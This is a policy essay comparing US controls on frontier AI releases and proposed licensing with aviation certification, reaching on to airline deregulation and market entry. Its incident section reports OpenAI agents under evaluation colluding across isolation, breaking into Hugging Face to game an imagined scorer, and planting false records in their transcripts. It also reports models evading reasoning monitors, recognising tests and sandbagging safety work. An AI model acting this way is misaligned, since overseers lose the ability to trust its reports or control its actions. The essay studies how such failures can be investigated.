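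According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and the department could reimpose the controls. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and received permission for a broad release in July.

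Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that month that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to, because this kind of notice does not follow the procedure for licences (S&P Global, 2026). He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but that assessing them was CAISI's job, not his bureau's. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

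That threat makes the process hard to call voluntary. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both concluded that the government now approves releases in practice. The second accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that secret criteria would let a president favour one company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, so many people suspected the action was punishment. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the department gave outsiders little information that could rule it out.

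### Rules the public cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the beginning of August but did not publish it. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

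Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October, the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 60 pages in the government's index, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited national security secrecy among its reasons for withholding that document.

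The FAA's power to refuse comes with features that Anthropic did not get in June.

| | FAA | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Publishes its rules in advance, and a company that shows its design is safe and meets them has a right to the certificate | Published no test for when a model is too dangerous |
| Reasons | Names the unsafe condition in each airworthiness directive | Cited its legal powers but no specific danger |
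| Way back | States the inspection or repair that lets the aircraft fly again | Stated none at first, then negotiated terms with Anthropic |
| Appeal | A company that loses a certificate can go to the NTSB and then to a federal court | The export-control law excludes most ordinary court review |

Two of the world's leading AI models were unavailable for nearly three weeks without public reasons comparable to those the FAA gives. Speed does not explain the difference, since the FAA grounded the MD-11 within days and still told operators publicly what to do. In an emergency, the FAA can also suspend a certificate immediately, but the holder can appeal and the NTSB must decide within 60 days. In June 1979, after an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed at Chicago, killing 273 people, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate. It restored the certificate five weeks later, after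 settling on new inspection and maintenance requirements.

Secrecy is easier to justify in AI than in aviation. Publishing details of a cracked engine pylon doesn't help anyone make an engine fall off, but publishing a method for getting past a model's safeguards would help criminals at once. That justifies withholding the method, but not the rule for when a model must be reviewed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing the level of ability that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified. Export officials already publish performance limits for computer hardware, so a chip company can work out whether it needs a licence.

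Reasons and appeals could work in a similar way. The government could show the developer its evidence in confidence, and a judge could review classified material privately, as American judges sometimes do in other national security cases. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

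Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He has a point about flexibility, since officials can write a letter in an afternoon and a rule may take a year. But other developers learn very little from an unexplained refusal. Every operator knew which part to inspect after the FAA's directive on the MD-11, whereas OpenAI learned from Lutnick's letter that the government could stop a release, but not what GPT-5.6 would have to do to avoid being blocked.

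## Whether AI failures can be seen and traced to a cause

The FAA could tell MD-11 operators which part to inspect because an engine had torn away at an airport and investigators had the broken pieces. Reporting systems and accident investigations, the parts of aviation that seem easiest to borrow, depend on somebody noticing a failure and being able to find out why it happened. An air crash helps with both:

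- It is public and has a date and a place. No airline can hide a missing aircraft.
- It leaves wreckage and usually recordings of the flight and the pilots' voices.
- It harms particular people, whose families, insurers and governments want an explanation.
- The aircraft is one of many near-identical ones. Investigators can test an intact one, and a repair that works on it should work on the rest.

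### How two lost Comets changed the rules

The Comet, made by the British company de Havilland, opened the first passenger jet service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than usual. The *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955) found that de Havilland had tested the cabin to twice its working pressure, well beyond the rules, which required it to withstand one and a third times that pressure without lasting damage.

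De Havilland and the British authorities believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly crack a part that could easily bear any one of them. In 1953 De Havilland also pressurised a test section another 16,000 times, although it expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights.

On 10 January 1954, a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights. A committee of engineers thought fire was the most likely cause and had BOAC modify everything they suspected, which did not include the cabin structure. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April, another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and within four days the government withdrew the Comet's certificate.

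The second loss narrowed the search, because both aircraft had failed near the top of their climb and the modifications seemed to rule out many other causes. Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped it up to flying pressure. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. This Comet had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin split at the corner of a window after another 1,830 simulated flights. The two lost aircraft had made 1,290 and 900 flights. These differences did not surprise the engineers, because the fatigue lives of supposedly identical structures can differ by a factor of nine.

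By the end of August, searchers had recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft from the seabed. An Italian fishing boat trawled up the most useful piece, a section of the cabin roof where the first fracture had occurred.

The Comet's windows had rounded corners, with a radius of four inches according to fatigue tests reported in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962). *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* both give a version of the popular account, in which the windows were square and cracked at their corners. The Elba aircraft first broke beside an opening in the roof for radio aerials, probably at a bolt hole near the corner. The court concluded that the stress around all such openings was higher than de Havilland had realised. The shape of the openings contributed, but rounder windows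 alone would not have corrected the company's misleading test.

The section that lasted 16,000 cycles had earlier been tested at twice working pressure. According to the FAA, this overload made the metal at its window corners more resistant to fatigue than in any Comet in service. In July 1956, a revised British rule required manufacturers to test a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service in a new version four years after the grounding.

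Even this investigation left gaps. The Naples wreckage lay more than 3,000 feet underwater, and the court could say only that the cause was possibly the same. A third Comet had broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people, and the official cause is still a thunderstorm.

Downer calls some accidents "epistemic accidents", meaning they were caused by a belief that engineers had good reason to hold but that turned out to be false. He contrasts them with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults happen to coincide. Engineers learn little from a normal accident because the same coincidence is unlikely to occur twice, whereas a false belief can keep causing accidents until somebody finds it.

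Downer's main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage in 1988 and still landed. He argues that if it had vanished at sea, other 737s would have failed in the same way. AI developers share many methods and assumptions, so a failure at one company could warn the others if someone can identify the mistaken assumption behind it.

### Which AI failures leave evidence

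AI failures meet the conditions for this kind of learning to very different degrees.

| Failure | Time and place | Victim | Record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in a logged chat | Known | Usually the user | The conversation | The user, and the developer if it looks |
| Event inside a laboratory | Known | Sometimes nobody outside | Often very detailed | The developer |
| Misuse by a third party | Known for the crime, often not for the model's part in it | Usually known | With the developer, or nowhere if the model is open-weight | The victim sees only the crime |
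| Slow effect on many users | None | Nobody in particular | Scattered over millions of chats | Perhaps researchers with a comparison group |
| Work done badly without any sign | Unknown | Often unknown | Looks like ordinary work | Someone who repeats the work |

Among AI failures, mistakes in logged chats are the most like plane crashes because they leave a detailed record. If a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, the developer can find the exact words, the time and the model version, and send the same question to that version again. But the developer may never learn of the mistake unless the user complains.

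When someone misuses an AI system, the evidence is often split. The police may know about a fraud but not that the criminal used a chatbot, while the developer has the conversations but doesn't know about the fraud.

Slow effects are much harder to detect. Suppose a popular chatbot's remarks raised the share of patients who stop taking a prescribed medicine from 5% to 5.1%. Among ten million patients, 10,000 more people would stop, and none of them could show that the chatbot was the reason. At the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 750,000 patients in each of two groups, one with the chatbot and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer could give different versions to randomly chosen users, but it would not normally know who had stopped taking the medicine.

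Reviewers can miss bad work even when they read it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Poor research can look like an honest attempt at a difficult problem, so a reviewer may have to repeat the work or compare many similar tasks to tell the difference.

Events inside a laboratory leave some of the best records, but the developer holds nearly all of them. Outsiders know a good deal about one such event, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, partly because it had a victim outside the company.

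### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log could show what the agents did, but OpenAI had the evidence of why they did it.

OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account of the agents' actions. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its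 models.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

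About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The test's developers estimate that they unintentionally included 30–40% of target programs that cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

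Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and that they were joining because it would help the others. Accident investigators rarely get such direct evidence of motive, and usually have to infer a pilot's intentions from what the pilot said aloud and did with the controls.

The evidence still had weaknesses. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records that agents had planted about their own actions. The ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR estimates that it saw only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board.

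The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. In one analysis it overlooked a large amount of data, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

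The other 95% or so of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. METR could not query it, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The agreed scope excluded larger questions, including how training had produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called in July for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

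The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. Agents had been setting up similar message boards during training since May. On 4 July, their heavy traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the security weakness it had found and erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and within a day agents were communicating again. Similarly, the Comet returned to service in March 1954 after engineers had repaired the faults they suspected but not the underlying cause.

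METR had much less authority than the Comet inquiry, which held public hearings where the parties could cross-examine witnesses. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether anything important was missing, and it reported no unexplained gaps. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted companies to grant "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and wanted lawmakers to consider compelling any that refused.

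In its technical report, OpenAI said it would tighten network and access controls for research systems, confine agents more strongly, regularly run automated tests of these defences and increase monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It also promised changes to how it trains its models and a central process for responding to incidents. It concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Part of the remedy therefore already existed, but OpenAI had not applied it to the test.

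Based on the incident, OpenAI also built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Of all the changes, this one is the most like the 1956 rule on cabin tests, but it applies to only one company.

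### What logs and reruns can add

AI investigators also have advantages that the Comet investigators lacked. The Royal Aircraft Establishment needed a naval search, a fishing boat and a specially built tank to explain one crash. A developer can log everything an agent does and keep an exact copy of the model. The developer can then restart the agent from just before it went wrong and run it a thousand times, changing one condition at a time.

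Investigators can rerun an AI model under different conditions to test a theory, but they cannot crash the same aircraft again. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI could give some copies of the model only solvable tasks and tell others that nobody would read their transcripts. If far fewer of them then cheated, investigators would have experimental evidence that the impossible tasks or the imagined scorer had caused the cheating.

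Reruns can estimate how often a model fails, however, but may never reproduce the original event, because chance affects the model's output. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of devising a particular attack, a thousand reruns have a 37% chance of missing it. The July incident also arose among 1,200 agents responding to one another, so investigators would have to rerun the whole group, along with copies of the systems around it.

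A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The newsletter Transformer reports that, in its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests less informative. De Havilland's test section lasted longer than the Comets in service because earlier tests had altered the metal. Astra's perfect score on the new evaluation could likewise overstate how well it behaves in use, if it recognised the test.

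The written reasoning that revealed the agents' motives may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* found that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, such as when testers told them to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. If both findings hold, a newer model may fail less often but leave investigators a poorer record of its failures.

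### From a cause to a repair

Finding a cause is most useful when it leads to a repair that changes nothing else. Some causes of the July incident can be repaired this way. OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks from its test and separate the agents more securely, and engineers can check both changes directly.

The agents' readiness to cheat and to help one another is harder to fix. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. If so, the behavior comes from a skill that customers pay for, and the developer would have to teach its models when not to cooperate, then check that they still worked well together on legitimate tasks.

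A repair must also reach other models with the same fault. A developer can simultaneously update every copy of a model it hosts, much faster than airlines can modify a fleet. But METR notes reports of similar unauthorised message boards among other companies' agents. Those companies could learn from OpenAI's experience, though they would have to retrain and test their own models.

Even a perfect repair comes only after a failure, so the harm done before engineers fix a fault depends on how bad each failure is. The two Comet accidents of 1954 killed 56 people, an average of 28 each. Suppose a technology has 20 hidden faults and engineers need two accidents to trace each one. Finding them all would take 40 accidents, which would kill 1,120 people over many years at 28 deaths per accident, or 40 million people at a million deaths per accident.

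For catastrophic risks, this method can therefore work only if milder failures come first and share the same causes. The Hugging Face incident may be such a case, because it revealed with fairly little harm that agents would knowingly exceed their instructions and work together to cheat. But the agents also extensively researched how to falsify their own records. As far as METR could tell, they wanted to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. METR warns that sufficiently ambitious and successful tampering might not be detectable from the transcripts at all. Investigators would then have the least evidence about some of the most dangerous failures.

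## Whether licensing would protect the largest developers

Many opponents of licensing accept that frontier models can be dangerous, but object that licensing would reduce competition. They argue that if every new model needs government approval, the companies best able to pay for it will end up with fewer rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, have both proposed federal rules. Aviation seems to support this argument, since its certification is very strict and two companies make nearly all large airliners.

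### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking it. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He later compared the agency that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks thinks AI is "too powerful to centralize".

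In May 2026, when the White House was reportedly considering an approval process, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic or OpenAI could afford the process much more easily than a start-up could. He added that licensing makes companies standardise their products, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. He did not doubt that Sam Altman was sincere when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but he quoted the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities had often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition".

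Large companies can also help write the rules. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, imagines the makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic reaches the market. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed in October that the company had shared its draft bill with a small number of congressional offices, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill. Lobbying of this kind is ordinary, but few start-ups can afford it.

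Hashim also thought the draft served Anthropic's business interests, but his reason was that it was too weak. A large company can profit from lax rules or strict ones, so its support for a rule is poor evidence of whom the rule would hurt.

Developers of open-weight models also worry that they could not meet the duties of a certificate holder. The holder of an aircraft's type certificate must report defects and design repairs. Concorde retired in 2003 partly because Airbus, the successor to its makers, decided to stop supporting it. An open-weight model may come from a university group or a few volunteers, and strangers may alter it after release. If the law required somebody to pay for tests and answer for the model indefinitely, some of these developers could not publish. Miller expects their users would then have to buy access from companies such as Anthropic.

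### The airline licences that ended in 1978

American airlines once needed two kinds of permission. The first was a safety certificate, which they still need and which any company could get by meeting the published requirements. From 1938, an interstate airline also had to persuade a federal board, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, that "the public convenience and necessity" required its service. The board controlled fares and decided who could fly which routes, and existing airlines could argue at its hearings that a newcomer was unnecessary. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join the scheduled domestic industry and granted none of them.

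The board had no authority over airlines that stayed within one state, which allows a rough comparison. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, under federal safety rules. In the mid-1970s it charged about half as much between Los Angeles and San Francisco as interstate airlines charged over similar distances. California's good weather and heavy traffic probably explain some of the gap, but safety certification does not, because Pacific Southwest needed it too.

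Congress voted in 1978 to phase out federal control of routes and fares, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA kept its safety rules, and the fatal accident rate continued to fall over the following decades. Ending the route licences let dozens of new airlines start flying, but many later failed or merged, and four airlines now carry most domestic passengers.

People who cite airlines as proof that licensing kills competition are usually describing the economic licence. Neither Anthropic's framework nor *Certified Safe* would require a developer to show that the market needs another model. But an official who can refuse a model without having to follow published criteria has some of the board's freedom to protect existing companies, even if the law never mentions competition. The unpublished framework that the White House finished in August is probably more dangerous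 for newcomers than a long public list of tests.

### Why two companies make large airliners

Safety certification could still limit competition by being expensive. Several companies have tried to enter the airliner business or stay in it since 1970, and what happened to them suggests how much certification mattered.

| Aircraft | Certificate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300 | Europe and the FAA, 1974 | Airbus went more than a year without an order, survived on money from European governments, and eventually matched Boeing |
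| Lockheed L-1011 | FAA, 1972 | Lockheed built 250, lost about $2.5 billion and stopped making airliners |
| Bombardier C Series | Canada, 2015; EASA and FAA, 2016 | Bombardier spent about $6 billion on development, then gave Airbus control in 2018 for a nominal sum |
| Mitsubishi SpaceJet | None | Mitsubishi cancelled it in 2023, after 15 years and about a trillion yen |
| COMAC C919 | China, 2022 | It flies for Chinese airlines; in 2025, EASA's head expected European approval to take another three to six years |

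Airbus, Lockheed and Bombardier all got their aircraft certified and then struggled to sell enough of them. Mitsubishi is the clearest case of a company that failed because of certification. It admitted that it had not understood the process well enough at the start, though it also blamed the cost of continuing and doubts about the American market. The C919 shows that the need for foreign approval can keep a newcomer out of markets abroad even after its own government has certified the aircraft.

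Even if certification were free, a new airliner manufacturer would face higher costs than established rivals because it had built fewer aircraft. The engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that each doubling of an aircraft's total production cuts the labour needed for the next one by about 20%. At that rate, the hundredth aircraft takes 23% as much labour as the first, and the thousandth takes 11%. A newcomer building its hundredth airliner would need about twice the labour of a rival building its thousandth. It would also need mechanics, spare parts and trained pilots around the world.

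Certification favours established manufacturers partly because they can amend old certificates. Boeing can launch a derivative such as the 737 MAX this way, which usually takes years less than certifying a new type, while a newcomer has no certificate to amend. An AI regulator that reviewed only the differences between a model and its approved predecessor would give Anthropic or Google the same advantage. The regulator could reduce that advantage by publishing requirements that later applicants can use. Archer applied for its air taxi certificate about two years after Joby, but the FAA issued the two companies' final requirements within three months of each other in 2024.

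### Light aircraft and air taxis

The evidence against certification is stronger for small aircraft. Dourado puts the cost of developing an airliner through certification in the billions of dollars, including design work a company would do anyway. A maker of four-seat aircraft has far fewer sales to spread such costs over. He blames type certification for decades of stagnation in personal flying, arguing that new designs became harder to justify after the government tightened the rules in 1945 and 1965.

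The timing fits only partly, because the second tightening, in 1965, cannot easily explain a collapse that began in the late 1970s. American manufacturers built 17,811 general-aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Fuel prices, recession and a large stock of used aircraft played a part. Manufacturers also blamed lawsuits, and in 1994 Congress barred most claims against them over aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, soon started again. Still, Dourado may be right about design, since Cessna's best-known model was the 172, which the government had first certified in 1955.

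The FAA has since loosened the rules several times. In 2004 it created the light-sport category, whose aircraft need no type certificate. Within about ten years, manufacturers had brought more than 100 models to market, many of them from small European companies. This is the best evidence from aviation that removing a certification requirement brings in new firms. The change did not make those firms prosperous, however, and Cessna abandoned its own light-sport aircraft after selling about 200.

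In 2017, the FAA rewrote Part 23, the rules for small certified aircraft, to set broader goals and let companies meet them through industry standards. Worldwide deliveries of piston aircraft rose from 1,085 in 2017 to 1,772 in 2024, according to the manufacturers' association GAMA. Established companies such as Cirrus, Cessna and Piper sold most of them, largely using designs from before the rewrite, so the growth does not show that the new rules helped newcomers.

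The 2025 rule known as MOSAIC goes further, allowing light-sport aeroplanes with four seats and speeds of up to 250 knots. Its provisions for new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, too recently to show any effect on entry. Dourado expects safety to improve as well, because builders who now choose experimental aircraft may move to the better-regulated category. The FAA has warned that overly strict certification can "prevent the adoption of safety enhancing technologies".

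Dourado also points out that engineers gain experience in the more loosely regulated categories, so a company that wants to build airliners can hire people who have already designed small aircraft. The American nuclear regulator uses the same licensing framework for a five-watt university reactor as for other research and power reactors, and he thinks this leaves new nuclear companies short of experienced staff. An AI law that left small models unregulated would similarly let engineers keep gaining experience on them.

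Air taxi companies show how much money a newcomer may need when it cannot avoid certification. Joby reported net losses of about $1.6 billion from 2021 to 2024, and Archer about $1.7 billion. Those losses include accounting charges and the costs of design and factories as well as certification. Lilium, a German rival, raised more than $1 billion and became insolvent in 2024 before carrying a passenger. Start-ups are ahead of Boeing and Airbus in this field despite the high costs, but they have needed rich backers such as Toyota, which has invested heavily in Joby.

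### What approval and compliance cost elsewhere

Economists have measured the effect of regulation on entry more directly in other industries. The classic case is the American drug law of 1962, which required companies to prove that their medicines worked. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman used the industry's earlier record to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to 16, and he attributed the whole decline to the law.

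That probably attributed too much of the decline to the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was milder. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. Something other than American law was therefore reducing output in both countries, and the law could explain roughly a further halving in America. In 1990, Thomas found that the burden of regulation had fallen much more heavily on smaller American companies. Their research productivity collapsed, while that of the largest companies dropped only modestly. The largest companies also gained sales because they faced fewer competitors. Sacks and Lyons predict a similar result for AI.

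Parker Rogers studied the reverse change, in which the FDA moved some types of medical device into a less strict class. The deregulated types attracted more new companies and more inventions than similar devices that stayed under the old rules, especially from small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. Rogers suggests that greater exposure to lawsuits made manufacturers more careful. His result supports Lyons, who wants courts to discipline AI companies. However, regulators chose these devices for looser rules because they already understood them fairly well.

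Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, imposed compliance costs without requiring approval. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved launches of new ones. Other changes to the store might account for some of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after enforcement began in 2018. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, and Google gained relative to smaller rivals. The number of suppliers per site recovered by the end of 2018.

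Together, these studies make the cost argument credible. But they concern laws that covered nearly every firm in the market, which most AI proposals would not do.

### Sparing the small firms

Kahn reports that Amodei replied to Sacks by saying Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. The main tool is its framework's exemption for firms below both $500 million in annual AI revenue and $1 billion in AI research spending.

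Suppose staff, tests and audits for compliance cost $20 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), so $20 million is less than five hours of that spending. A company with a total budget of $100 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, but it would normally be exempt. For any firm the rule covered, compliance would cost less than 4% of its AI revenue or less than 2% of its research spending. Miller's complaint that a ten-person start-up could not cope is therefore weak against this framework, although it would apply to a law without exemptions.

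Exemptions can encourage companies to stay below the limit. Many French labour rules apply once a company has 50 employees, and France has far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. An AI company is unlikely to refuse revenue to avoid a $20 million bill, but it might split itself up or delay a large project. Phasing in the duties as companies grow would reduce the incentive to do this. Lawmakers would also have to raise the limits as the market grew, or the law would gradually cover the firms it was meant to exempt.

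A second defence of licensing is that approval costs little compared with developing frontier AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and a newcomer now faces a bill many times larger. The defence is weaker for companies behind the frontier, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. If that cost fell to about $1 million, which *Certified Safe* projected for one level of ability by 2028, a $20 million review would cost twenty times as much as training.

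### Whether computation identifies the right firms

Anthropic's coverage rule combines the exemption with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which Sacks has attacked. In October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the company's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> operations behind leading models, so the costs would fall on developers of weaker ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

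Four days later, Anthropic published figures that undercut both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. For those models, Sacks's hundredfold gap shrinks to less than tenfold, though his figure may still be right for the very largest models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more.

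The disclosure reveals a bigger problem for higher thresholds. California's reporting law, which starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would leave out many of the Claude models of 2026, although lawmakers plainly had their developer in mind. The same commenter had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but lowered his estimate after reading Kaplan. Regulators would therefore need access to developers' records to know which models a threshold covers.

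A lower threshold would also soon become inaccurate. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and soon afterwards a newcomer could match it without being covered. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more developers of unremarkable models above the threshold, as *Certified Safe* warned.

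Other measures of training have similar faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect the later stage, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital cites three successive Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new models.

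Financial limits are the most useful for preventing entrenchment, because a developer that halves its computation with a better algorithm is still just as rich. Revenue and research spending show which companies can afford a review, but tests of ability are needed to identify the models that require one. Whoever writes the coverage rule must still decide whether to exempt a poor company with a dangerous model, which would protect competition at the expense of safety.

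### Free tests and trusted certificates

Governments could pay for the review of a small company's model. Twenty reviewers paid $500,000 a year would earn about $830,000 for a month's work on it. The FDA already waives its application fee, which exceeds $4 million, for a small company's first new drug.

Judging by aviation, free reviews would probably remove only a small part of the burden. The FAA does not charge American manufacturers for a type certificate, yet Joby still had very large losses. Most of the expense comes from the company's own tests and from waiting. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would lose that much during a 30-day review, while an established rival could keep selling its previous model. Speed therefore matters more to newcomers than fees do, and a regulator could help by reviewing their first applications before incumbents' updates.

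A certificate may also help a newcomer by giving customers a reason to trust it. American airlines had little reason to rely on a new Brazilian manufacturer in the 1970s, but regional carriers bought Embraer's small Bandeirante airliner once the FAA had certified it. Likewise, a hospital that cannot judge an unfamiliar company's model might accept it if a regulator had approved it.

How much a licence would help a newcomer earn trust depends on what the regulator tests. If a model passed the tests for catastrophic dangers in Anthropic's framework, a hospital would still know almost nothing about whether it gives wrong drug doses. The newcomer would bear the cost of approval and gain little reputation from it. The argument from trust supports a certificate for a particular use, such as medical advice, much better than a general licence for frontier models.

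Kahn reports that Amodei also wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". A developer could meet a duty to test before publication without promising to repair every later copy. Such a duty would answer the complaint that nobody could hold the licence, but it would not solve the problem of controlling the copies.

### Liability and pacing

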